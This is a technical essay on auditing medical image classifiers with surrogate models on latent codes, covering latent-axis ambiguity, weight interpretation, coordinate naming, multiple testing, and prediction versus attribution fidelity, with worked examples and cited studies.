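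The vertebra scans pose a similar problem. When Atad and colleagues edited one vertebra to look healthier, a piece of lung appeared in the image, as if the vertebra had moved up the spine to where fractures are uncommon. Their linear model had apparently learned to associate position with fractures. Another classifier trained on these scans could do the same, and both might then miss a fracture in the upper spine. A simple model may be especially prone to such shortcuts, because a code is likely to record a coarse property like position, while the fracture itself may be harder to extract.

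In both examples, an auditor with correct labels would at least notice the shared errors. Mistakes in the labels are harder to detect. Atad and colleagues used chest X-ray labels that a program had extracted from written reports. If such a program regularly misread one phrase, both models could learn the mistake, and their wrong answers would match the test labels.

To remove an unwanted feature, Song and colleagues set its coordinate to zero before training. They write that the resulting model contains no information about make-up or smiling. That claim is too strong, because some of the thousands of other coordinates may also vary with the smile. Accuracy did not change, as one would expect if they did. The auditor can test the claim by training a model to predict smiling from the remaining coordinates.

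A more reliable remedy is to change the images used to fit the comparison model. If equal shares of the men and women in those images are smiling, the smile no longer helps to predict gender. A classifier that relies on smiles should then disagree with the comparison model on some smiling men and unsmiling women. For the vertebrae, the auditor could include equal shares of fractured and healthy vertebrae from each level of the spine. Both remedies require the auditor to suspect the shortcut already. Only tests on classifiers with known shortcuts can measure how often a comparison model exposes a shortcut that nobody suspected.

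## What the weights on latent coordinates mean

Suppose a logistic regression fitted to latent codes gives the same answer as a knee classifier on 97% of held-out X-rays, and its largest weight is on coordinate 7. When the auditor varies coordinate 7 and decodes the results, the joint space widens and narrows. Even with such high fidelity, this doesn't establish that the classifier relies mainly on the joint space, because a weight also depends on how the latent space happens to be laid out and on what the other coordinates encode.

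### Rotating the latent space

Many generative models draw their codes from a round Gaussian prior, in which the coordinates are independent and all have mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution looks the same from every direction. An auditor could therefore apply any rotation Q to the codes, so that z' = Qz, and adjust everything else to match:

$$E'(x) = Q\,E(x), \qquad G'(z') = G(Q^\top z'), \qquad w' = Qw.$$

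The new generator produces the same images with the same frequencies. The surrogate's predictions don't change either, because $w'^\top z' = w^\top Q^\top Q z = w^\top z$. But a 45-degree rotation changes a weight vector of (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71). The auditor would conclude from the original codes that the surrogate uses one coordinate and ignores the other, but from the rotated codes that it uses both equally.

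After the rotation, a step of λ along the whole weight vector w' still decodes to the same image, G(E(x) + λw), so a sequence of edits like Schutte and colleagues' doesn't depend on the choice of axes. A decision tree's rules do depend on it, because the rotation turns a split on one coordinate into a diagonal boundary. ABELE's rules are therefore specific to the axes of one particular autoencoder.

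Rescaling a latent coordinate changes the edits as well as the weights. Suppose the weights are (1, 1), and someone doubles every value of the second coordinate and adjusts the generator to produce the same images as before. The second weight falls to 0.5 and the predictions stay the same. An edit that follows the weights is now a step of (1, 0.5), which is (1, 0.25) in the old space instead of (1, 1), so it changes whatever the second coordinate controls by less. This matters for StyleGAN's space W, which has no fixed distribution, so the scale of its coordinates is a by-product of training. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation at least makes the weights comparable.

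### What unlabelled images leave open

Researchers have tried to find meaningful axes by training generative models to produce disentangled codes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone can't guarantee success. For any prior with two or more independent coordinates, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution of codes unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. A generator adjusted to the new codes produces the same images. If the original code is disentangled, the transformed one is completely entangled, and a method that receives only images can't distinguish the two. The proof also covers uniform priors, which a rotation would alter, because the transformations can bend the space as well as rotate it.

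Real images may still have structure that a well-chosen method can exploit, so Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true properties they knew, using six methods, six settings for each and 50 random seeds. The seed and the setting seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick good models without labels. An auditor who retrains an autoencoder with a new seed may therefore find that coordinate 7 controls something else. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer account of this work, adds that measures of disentanglement don't always agree, so a high score on one is weak evidence that the axes are meaningful.

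The experiments also revealed a problem for auditors who use the mean of the encoder's cloud as the code. Although the methods made the coordinates of randomly sampled codes nearly uncorrelated, stronger pressure towards independence generally made the coordinates of the means more correlated with all but one method.

An ordinary variational autoencoder favours some axes over others because its encoder gives each coordinate its own variance, so its clouds can stretch along the axes but not diagonally. *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space* (Hayashi, 2026) measured this in a linear model whose ideal clouds can be calculated exactly. In the best axes, the encoder's clouds could match the ideal ones perfectly, but after a rotation the smallest possible mismatch was 0.474 nats, or about 0.7 bits. Training can therefore favour the axes that best fit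 the encoder's uncertainty, but a radiologist may have no name for them.

Labels can help a model recover the true properties of images, given further assumptions. In *Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders*, Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) train a simple classifier on the codes of a variational autoencoder. They note that in the plain version, any linear transformation of the relevant coordinates preserves accuracy, so they add a second encoder that also receives the label. They prove that this model recovers the true properties, apart from their order and scale, if the properties are independent of one another and Gaussian among images with the same label, and vary enough between labels. The basic proof also assumes noiseless images, unlimited data and the correct number of coordinates.

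Labels can determine the axes. Suppose, for example, that two independent properties both have variance 1 in healthy knees, but variances of 4 and 1 in diseased ones. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are still uncorrelated in healthy knees, but in diseased knees their covariance is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Only the original axes keep the coordinates uncorrelated in both groups.

The independence assumption is hard to satisfy in medical images. Joint narrowing and bone spurs may well occur together even among knees with the same grade, and the method could then mix the two. Taeb and colleagues identified the known properties in synthetic images, but they describe their results on chest X-rays only as promising.

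### Large weights without a signal

Even if the axes are meaningful, a coordinate can have a large weight without being related to the classifier's answer. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed this for brain recordings, and its simplest example also applies to latent codes. Suppose coordinate 1 records the size of a bone spur plus the exposure of the X-ray, and coordinate 2 records only the exposure. If the classifier responds only to spurs, the best surrogate subtracts coordinate 2 from coordinate 1 to remove the exposure, which gives weights of 1 and −1. An auditor who read these weights as evidence of what matters would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on exposure.

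The irrelevant coordinate can even have the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, one channel had a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the other 0.04. The best linear classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output had a correlation of 0.92 with the class. A channel that contains the signal can also have a small weight, and so be mistaken for an irrelevant one.

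Their correction multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. For a surrogate with a single score $w^\top z$, it is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_z\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top z)}.$$

Let the spur's size have variance 1 and the exposure variance 4, with no correlation between them. Then

$$\Sigma_z w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

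The score is the size of the spur, so its variance is 1 and a = (1, 0). The correction removes the exposure coordinate from the explanation. The product $\Sigma_z w$ is the covariance of each coordinate with the surrogate's score, which is how *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a study of brain scans, calculates it.

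The corrected values can also mislead in the other direction. We can add a third coordinate, for soft tissue, to the invented example. It has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with spur size, but no correlation with exposure.

| Coordinate | What it records | Weight | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the spur plus exposure | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Exposure | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Soft tissue | 0 | 0.6 |

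Soft tissue has a weight of zero in the surrogate, but its corrected value is 0.6 because patients with larger spurs tend to have more soft tissue. The weight measures how the score responds when one coordinate changes and the others stay fixed. The corrected value describes how the coordinate varies with the score across the dataset. An auditor needs both to avoid wrongly concluding that the classifier relies on exposure or soft tissue.

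The two vectors also produce different edits. A step along the weights enlarges the spur and reduces the exposure, while a step along the corrected vector enlarges the spur and adds soft tissue, so neither changes the spur alone. An advantage of the corrected vector is that its edits don't depend on the scale of the coordinates. If someone doubles one coordinate, as in the earlier example, and recalculates the covariance, a step along the corrected vector decodes to the same image as before.

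### Properties that change together

When two coordinates are strongly correlated, few images help separate their effects, so their weights become unstable. In linear regression, a correlation of 0.95 makes the standard error of each weight about 3.2 times as large as it would be without the correlation. Most of the weight may fall on one coordinate in one sample and on the other in the next, with hardly any effect on the surrogate's fidelity.

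Edits have a related problem, because the direction in latent space that makes a face look older may also turn the hair grey and dim the lighting. InterFaceGAN, a method for editing faces generated by a GAN, partly solves this with conditional edits, which use the same subtraction suggested earlier for keeping a smile out of a change of gender. To change age while holding hair colour constant, it moves codes along $n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\, n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are unit vectors perpendicular to the flat boundaries fitted for age and grey hair.

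Let $n_1$ = (0.8, 0.6) and $n_2$ = (0, 1). A step of length 1 along $n_1$ raises the age score by 1 and the greyness score by 0.6. Subtracting the component of $n_1$ along $n_2$ leaves (0.8, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. A step of length 1 along this new direction doesn't affect the greyness score but raises the age score by only 0.8, so the edit needs a step 25% longer to make the face look equally old. If the two original directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.95 instead of 0.6, the step would need to be about 3.2 times as long as the one along $n_1$, and the generator might no longer produce a plausible face.

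Conditional editing controls only for properties that have a fitted boundary. If the auditor hasn't fitted one for lighting, the lighting will still change when the auditor edits age. Even with a boundary for hair colour, the method only holds a linear score constant, so the hair in the picture may still change.

A clean edit can also leave out part of the explanation, because the classifier may use grey hair to estimate age. The auditor should therefore run the classifier on both kinds of edit, with step lengths that raise the age score equally. If the classifier's output rises by 0.30 after the ordinary edit and by 0.05 after the conditional one, most of the effect probably came from the hair, or from something else that the subtraction removed with it.

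### How a coordinate gets its name

People name a coordinate by varying it, decoding the images and describing what changes. Their descriptions can easily reflect what they hoped to find. The most careful published procedure for describing such changes comes from *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), which used no surrogate and no weights. The paper audits five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, that can separate melanomas from harmless lesions that resemble them.

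For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained one generator on images taken through a dermatoscope, which magnifies the skin, and one on ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator makes two versions of an image, one that the classifier rates benign and one that it rates malignant. An earlier version of the technique could also change features that the classifier ignored, because its discriminator compared each generated image with real images that the classifier had given a particular score. DeGrave and colleagues trained their discriminator to compare generated images with any real images, so training no longer rewarded these changes.

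They kept 100 dermatoscope images and 92 clinical photographs whose pairs, for all five classifiers, had changed the classifier's answer as intended and contained no obvious artefacts. Two dermatologists examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which version the classifier had rated malignant. They recorded which version looked more like a melanoma and what differed between the two. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list of standard terms, which the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs and could add to.

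Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually appeared in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect, except with ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, which it had never been trained on. The classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, brown spots and texture. A pink tint shifted DeepDerm's predictions toward benign and those of Scanoma, one of the apps, toward malignant.

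DeGrave and colleagues checked the pink tint without a generator, by shifting the colours of 20,260 real images with a standard formula. The classifiers' outputs moved in the directions the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. This is much stronger evidence than a name, because it shows that a change in colour alone affects the classifiers. The researchers couldn't do the same for most other features, because there is no reliable way to add, say, an atypical pigment network without changing anything else.

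DeGrave and colleagues also found that all five classifiers tended to give a more malignant rating when the surrounding skin was darker. The generators may have mixed skin tone with lighting, so the classifiers could be responding to either, and an auditor who named the change "skin tone" would be claiming more than the images support. The researchers consider both possibilities worrying, partly because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

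The frequencies depend partly on how strongly a feature affects a classifier, but also on how many images the feature is relevant to, which changes the generator makes easily, and what dermatologists notice, so they don't measure the strength of the effect. The screening may have affected them too, since it excluded every image for which any of the five generators had failed.

An auditor can name a latent coordinate by showing reviewers pairs of images that differ only in that coordinate. The reviewers shouldn't know the coordinate's weight, and they need to be able to report that nothing recognisable has changed.

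### Patterns that fail a statistical check

Another way to name a coordinate is to correlate it with known measurements, such as the volume of a brain region. With enough coordinates and regions, some correlations will look convincing by chance. In *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on 818 brain scans of healthy people and of people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. They reduced its codes to a few components and correlated these with the average amount of grey matter in each of 116 regions.

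They point out that, with 300 scans, a correlation of 0.11 is statistically significant even though it explains only about 1.2% of the variance. Running many tests makes this worse. Three layers of the network, three components and 116 regions give 1,044 correlations, and about 52 of them would pass a test at the 5% level even if none were real. In one comparison between diagnostic groups, Gorriz and colleagues found that many apparent associations disappeared after ordinary significance testing, and more after a stricter correction.

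The method used to find the components made an even larger difference. Gorriz and colleagues counted a region as significant if a cautious upper limit on the error in telling two groups apart was below 50%. When they compared healthy people with mildly impaired people, principal component analysis, which ignores the diagnoses, found no significant regions in any layer. All 116 regions were significant in every layer with partial least squares, which uses the diagnoses to choose its components. The researchers attribute this mainly to overfitting. The two groups' brains may still differ, but a result in which every region is significant doesn't show where. For Alzheimer's disease, where the differences are larger, both methods found all 116 regions significant in several layers.

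Like partial least squares, a surrogate is fitted using the classifier outputs it is meant to explain. With 300 images and codes of 512 numbers, an unpenalised linear model can almost always reproduce any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. If the auditor then uses the same 300 images to correlate image properties with the surrogate's score, the correlations may be only an artefact of the fit. The auditor therefore needs to compute them on images that were not used to fit the surrogate.

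### Codes written one way and read another

An auditor usually relies on both the encoder and the decoder to interpret a weight, because the surrogate's inputs come from the encoder and the coordinates' names come from decoded images. Hayashi proved that, in systems that divide a latent space into a small number of discrete codes, good reconstructions don't guarantee that a value means the same in the encoder and the decoder. Such a system uses one rule, usually fitted to the encoder's output, to decide which code an image is written as, and another, based on the decoder's output, to decide which code it is read as.

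The proof divides a square latent space into a grid, where a cell's row gives the code as written and its column gives the code as read. With three codes, one model's images lie in cells (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), so the two codes always agree. Another model's images lie in (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), so the codes never agree. Both decoders can reproduce every image perfectly, and each code occurs equally often in both models. Hayashi shows that none of the usual training statistics can distinguish the two models, but a table counting how often each written code occurs with each read code can.

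This example is artificial, but Hayashi also found imperfect agreement in five autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. With ten codes, the written and read codes agreed for 77.0% of codes sampled for real images and 52.5% of codes drawn from the prior. Agreement depends heavily on the rules, and switching between four pairs of rules changed it by a median of 0.565 across 240 other trained models.

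Surrogates usually receive continuous coordinates, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But an auditor who divides a coordinate into "low" and "high" is using discrete codes. Suppose decoded images suggest that high values of coordinate 12 mean a deep fracture. The auditor can sort real scans by their encoded value of coordinate 12, have radiologists judge the depth of each fracture without seeing the values, and tabulate the results. If many scans with high values show shallow fractures, the name "deep fracture" doesn't fit the values the surrogate receives.

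Re-encoding an edited image can reveal a related problem. If the auditor raises coordinate 12 by 1 and decodes the result, the encoder should return a code in which coordinate 12 is higher by about 1 and little else has changed. The auditor has to test this on edited codes, because if a real image is reconstructed perfectly, the encoder will return the same code whatever the coordinates mean.

### Checks before reporting a weight

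1. Train the generative model and its encoder at least twice with different random seeds, and fit a surrogate to each set of codes. Compare the edited images, because the numbering of the coordinates will differ. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained a generator, the same attributes varied between the benign and malignant versions. If the attributes change with the seed, they are a poor guide to the classifier.
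2. Put the coordinates on a common scale, and report each weight together with the coordinate's covariance with the surrogate's score, calculated on images kept out of the fitting.
3. Refit the surrogate to resampled images. If two coordinates keep exchanging weight, report them as a pair.
4. Shuffle the classifier's answers among the images, refit the surrogate and record its largest weight, ignoring the sign. Repeat this many times, and trust a real weight only if it is larger than 95% of these maxima.
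5. Have at least two reviewers name each important coordinate without seeing its weight, and test the name on real images that they haven't used for naming.
6. Change the named property by some other means, such as a colour shift or manual retouching, and query the audited classifier. Without this step, the auditor can report which properties go with the surrogate's score, but not that the classifier responds to them.

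## Models that agree on answers and differ on reasons

An auditor whose surrogate matches the classifier on 97% of images will want to know whether the two rely on the same evidence. Checking weights one at a time doesn't show whether they do overall. This is easier to test in language models, because a researcher can delete a sentence from the input and measure how much the model's answer changes.

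### Agreement on answers and agreement on evidence

Many companies sell access to a language model but keep its parameters secret, so researchers often study an open model and hope that their findings apply to the closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 questions that each come with a passage and have the answer "true" or "false". For each question x, they computed a model's log-odds,

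$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true}\,|\,x) - \log P(\text{false}\,|\,x),$$

which are positive if the model favours "true". Prediction fidelity is r², the squared correlation, between two models' log-odds over all the questions. The researchers then deleted one sentence at a time from the passage, the question or the instructions, and recorded the change,

$$\Delta\ell_i(x) = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i).$$

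Attribution fidelity is r² between two models' changes over all 27,516 deletions.

Suppose two models both answer "true" with log-odds of 3. Deleting the second sentence of the passage lowers the first model's log-odds to 0.5 and the second model's only to 2.9, while deleting the third sentence does the reverse. The models give the same answer with the same confidence but rely on different sentences.

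Across all 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity in every pair. Random variation between runs explains little of this gap, because repeated runs were consistent enough to allow an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913 for any pair.

Some of the 0.451 fidelity does not depend on the content of the sentences. For example, deleting the question tends to move both models away from their original answers. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's changes among sentences with the same role, position and answers from both models, a fidelity of 0.175 remained. For passage sentences alone, the shuffle left only 0.017, compared with an observed 0.404, so the models share some of their evidence. They shared less of it at a finer scale, with the median fidelity falling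 to 0.168 when single words were deleted instead of sentences.

None of these models was trained to imitate another, so they resemble comparison models more than surrogates. An auditor who uses r² should also report the correlation and the slope, because r² doesn't reflect scale or sign. It equals 1 if one model's score always changes by half as much as the other's, even if the change is always in the opposite direction.

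### With the true answer held fixed

Part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 comes from how the two figures are calculated. Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o have a prediction fidelity of 0.66 across all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions that have the same true answer. Both models usually answer correctly, so their log-odds form two clusters, and the distance between the clusters raises the correlation.

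In an invented example, two models each have average log-odds of +2 when the correct answer is "true" and −2 when it is "false". Their log-odds vary independently around these averages, with a variance of 1. If both answers are equally common, the correlation between the models' log-odds is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and the prediction fidelity is 0.64, although neither model's confidence predicts the other's once the answer is known. The shared averages don't raise attribution fidelity, because they are present both before and after a deletion and so cancel.

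The table gives medians over the 55 pairs for different sets of questions.

| Questions included | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity | Pairs in which prediction fidelity is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| True answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| True answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| "True", and both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
| "False", and both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

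The reversal in the last two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping only correct answers removes much of the variation in the log-odds, which lowers their correlation. Chlenski and colleagues offer this comparison only as a diagnostic. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, since pairs that ranked high on it nearly always ranked high on attribution fidelity too (rank correlation 0.94).

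An auditor of image classifiers should expect inflated agreement between models, because the scores of any two accurate fracture detectors will be correlated. Computing kappa on the labels doesn't remove this inflation, because kappa corrects for how often each model uses a label but not for both models being right. The simplest remedy is to compute the correlation separately for fractured and healthy vertebrae.

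### A version of the test for images

To adapt the test, an auditor could change one latent coordinate at a time instead of deleting a sentence. For image i with code $z_i$, and a step $\delta_j$ along coordinate j, the two models' scores move by

$$\Delta f_{ij} = s_f\big(G(z_i + \delta_j e_j)\big) - s_f\big(G(z_i)\big), \qquad \Delta g_{ij} = s_g(z_i + \delta_j e_j) - s_g(z_i),$$

where $e_j$ is 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere, and the scores are log-odds. A step of one standard deviation per coordinate would be a reasonable start. Both comparisons begin from the reconstruction $G(z_i)$ and not the original image, so the reconstruction gap doesn't distort them. The result is the r² between the two sets of moves, on images kept out of the fitting.

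In an invented audit of a knee classifier, the average moves are as follows.

| What the coordinate controls | Move in the classifier's score | Move in the surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| Joint narrowing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Size of bone spurs | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Exposure | 0 | 0 |
| Soft tissue | 0 | 0 |

If narrowing and spurs increase together in real patients, both scores rise by 2.0 as the disease gets worse, so ordinary X-rays don't reveal the difference. The attribution fidelity of these four averages is only 0.44. The auditor can calculate it without the names in the first column, because both models respond to the same change, whatever it looks like. The choice of coordinates still matters, since rotating the latent space would produce a different set of changes.

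A logistic regression is further limited in this test because a step along a coordinate changes its log-odds by the same amount on every image, the step times the weight, while a classifier may respond to that coordinate on only some images. Suppose one coordinate raises the classifier's log-odds by 2 in a quarter of the knee X-rays and has no effect in the rest, and three other coordinates never have any effect. No choice of weights can then give a linear surrogate an attribution fidelity above 0.20. To check whether this explains a low score, the auditor can average the changes in the classifier's log-odds for each coordinate and compare the averages with the surrogate's changes. If they match, the surrogate correctly describes the classifier's average response but not how that response varies between images, so it is a poor guide to any single flagged X-ray.

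How the auditor fits the surrogate also affects whether it responds to changes in an image as the classifier does. LIME and ABELE fit their surrogates to altered copies of an image, so training penalizes differences in these responses, whereas fitting a global surrogate to ordinary images does not. Adding edited images, labeled with the classifier's answers, to the global surrogate's training data may help, provided the auditor holds back other edits for testing.

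### Three networks and the same CT scans

Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, compared models' predictions and the evidence behind them on medical images, though without latent codes. They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer to detect lung cancer, using a collection of 1,190 CT scans. They then ran LIME on each network, dividing each test scan into the same regions for all three. The correlations between the networks' predicted probabilities were about 0.99 or higher, but the correlations between the weights LIME gave to the regions were only 0.22 to 0.25. Squaring the latter to match Chlenski and colleagues' scale gives 0.05 to 0.06.

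Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reach nearly identical predictions through fundamentally different visual reasoning. This conclusion is too strong because the only evidence for it comes from LIME. LIME alters the scan at random (1,000 times here), so two runs on the same network can give different weights. The paper doesn't report how closely repeated runs agree. If two runs on one network had a correlation of only 0.5, the expected correlation between two networks that relied on exactly the same regions would be no higher, and a correlation of 0.25 between networks would be half of that maximum.

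LIME's altered copies are also unlike real scans, so networks that all respond to the same tumour in a real scan could still react differently to artificial patches. Very confident networks are another problem because LIME models the probability. If removing a region lowers the probability of cancer from 99.9% to 99%, the log-odds fall by 2.3, but the probability falls by less than 0.01. When most of the changes are that small, noise can easily determine how LIME ranks the regions.

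The networks also disagree on some scans, despite the correlation of 0.99. The accuracies of the convolutional network, the ResNet50 and the transformer (97.91%, 98.61% and 93.75%) correspond to 3, 2 and 9 errors on 144 test images, so the transformer and the ResNet50 must have labeled at least seven scans differently. Poudel and Veksler also observed that the regions with the highest weights in the misclassified scans lay mostly outside the lungs. This could indicate a shortcut, but the three networks misclassified at most 14 scans between them, which is too few to establish a pattern without further tests.

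### What a close match can leave out

A surrogate can also match a network closely but miss the part of the network's behaviour that makes it worth using. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) showed this for networks that predict a number from tabular data. On medical insurance data, a linear surrogate reproduced the network's cost predictions with an R² of 0.92. Measured against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear baseline fitted directly to those costs had 0.78, and the surrogate had only 0.67.

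The surrogate predictably lost the network's advantage. No linear model can predict the true costs better than the one fitted to them, at least on the data used for fitting, so a linear surrogate can hardly do better than that baseline. However, its 11-point shortfall is surprisingly large. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the data on which Eshbaugh scored them, the shortfall would have to come from a linear part of the network's own error. Adding a simple linear correction to the network would then raise its R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical costs. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the fitting or from the split of the data, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

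The images that justify using a complex classifier are those that it gets right and a simpler comparison model gets wrong. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images contains 900 of these. A surrogate with a fidelity of 97% disagrees with the classifier on 300 images, and all 300 could be among the 900. It would then match the classifier on only 67% of the 900, so the auditor should report fidelity on this group separately.

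### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should stop relying on surrogates for decisions about health, liberty and similar matters. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation that accompanies a black box must be wrong somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that a user who can't be sure whether an explanation is correct can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

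Rudin points out that a surrogate can give nearly the same answers as the original model while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of also depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS may use only those, in a way that a linear model can't capture. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

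She recommends replacing the black box with a model that people can read. She points to a list of three rules that predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS does, using only age and the number of past crimes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) similarly recommends aiming for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box for all high-stakes decisions.

The auditor has both models' answers for every image, and so knows exactly where the surrogate gets the classifier's label wrong. This makes the argument about the 10% a less serious problem for an audit than it seems. The argument about features still applies in full to the other 90%, where the two models agree and the auditor can't tell from the labels whether their reasons match.

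That argument is most serious when the surrogate lacks the original model's inputs. Tan and colleagues' surrogate received all the features that the Chicago police said they used, but a surrogate fitted to latent codes never receives the pixels that the classifier uses. For example, the classifier may respond to the effects of a scanner setting that the code omits. If the code records the patient's age, and one hospital's older patients all went through the same scanner, the surrogate may give weight to age instead. An auditor who assumed that the classifier did the same would wrongly conclude that it relies on age.

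Whether a simple model could replace a deep network for classifying images depends on the task. Simple models fitted to latent codes performed nearly as well as deep networks on faces and vertebral fractures, but on skin lesions even a flexible network fitted to codes did much worse than one given the reconstructed images. Such a replacement would also not be interpretable in Rudin's sense, because the encoder that produces the codes is a neural network. Rudin thinks researchers can build some forms of interpretability directly into vision models without losing accuracy, but that would require designing a new classifier, which is more work than fitting a regression.

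### The surrogate as an idealised model

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that a surrogate computes a different function from the black box and sometimes gives a different answer, but argues that it can still be useful as an explanation. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models, which misrepresent their subject in some respects, and students who learn Newton's mechanics gain a real but partial understanding of why objects fall. A surrogate could give people the same kind of understanding of a classifier. LIME, for instance, only has to match the classifier on inputs similar to the one it explains. *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a short statement of the same position, adds the qualification "when things go well".

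Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes ways to check whether an idealisation is acceptable. On the account Sullivan adopts, an idealisation may distort only what has no effect on the result. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles don't interact. At low pressure and high temperature this assumption makes almost no difference, which physicists can confirm by adding terms for the interactions and finding that they are tiny. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. This assumption changed the result by shifting blame from highways to farms.

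Sullivan considers three possible rules based on this account. The map rule requires the surrogate to match the black box's output on every input. The elimination rule requires the black box to keep its answer when someone removes the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. The probabilistic rule relaxes either of these, requiring it to hold only with a probability above a chosen threshold. LIME and SHAP fail the map rule, since the best explanation method in one comparison reached only about 85% agreement. Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests the elimination rule, but doubts that either method reliably satisfies it.

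The map rule seems too strict as a test of Fleisher's reply. The ideal gas law would fail it too, because it is inaccurate at high pressure. A fair version would cover only the inputs where someone claims the surrogate works. The map rule also doesn't address reasons, as Sullivan points out. The elimination rule suits an audit better. The auditor can set the coordinates with the smallest weights to their average values together, decode the image and query the classifier again.

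The elimination test takes the coordinates that the surrogate ignores and sets them all to their averages together, which can reveal joint effects that changing one coordinate at a time would miss. Suppose a classifier calls a knee diseased if it has either a narrowed joint or a bone spur, and the patient has both. Removing either sign alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both seem irrelevant, but removing both reverses it. A surrogate that ignores very few coordinates will pass the test too easily, so the auditor should also report how many coordinates were set to their averages.

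### Finding where a surrogate stops working

Fleisher's reply is useful only to an auditor who can tell where the surrogate works. Chlenski and colleagues show that this is sometimes possible. They used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to explain GPT-4o, and ranked the BoolQ questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the most influential sentence was the same for both models on 82% of the questions. Guessing would have identified that sentence 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have identified it 63% of the time. On the remaining two thirds of the questions, the two models' most influential sentences matched only 47% of the time. The ranking can be computed without GPT-4o, so a user can apply it before trusting an explanation. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict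 whether the sentences would match.

The method works least well when the models disagree, and these cases matter most in an audit. When one of the closed models gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the right one, their most influential sentences matched on only 40% to 49% of the questions, even within the top third. When both gave the same wrong answer, the figure was 66% to 80%. If surrogates for image classifiers behave similarly, their explanations will be least reliable on the images flagged for review because of a disagreement.

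In Eshbaugh's second experiment, an auditor could not have inferred the linear surrogate's fidelity from the network's accuracy, or the reverse. The network learned to predict Californian house prices from data in the middle 80% of the income range, where the surrogate's R² with the network was about 0.65. In the lowest tenth of incomes, this fell to 0.29, although the network's own error hardly rose (from 0.519 to 0.548). In the highest tenth, R² stayed near 0.65, but the network's error rose to 0.927 and the surrogate became more accurate than the network.

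The drop to 0.29 may reflect less varied predictions for poorer districts rather than the more complicated network behavior that Eshbaugh suggests. R² falls when the network's predictions vary less within a group, even if the surrogate's errors are no larger. An auditor who computes fidelity for a subgroup, such as X-rays from one scanner, should therefore report the average size of the surrogate's errors next to R².

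### When the classifier has to stay

Rudin's advice is for those who build or buy classifiers. An outside auditor can recommend an interpretable model but still has to report on the one the hospital uses today. Rudin recognises that companies profit from keeping their models secret, and thinks only policy can change this.

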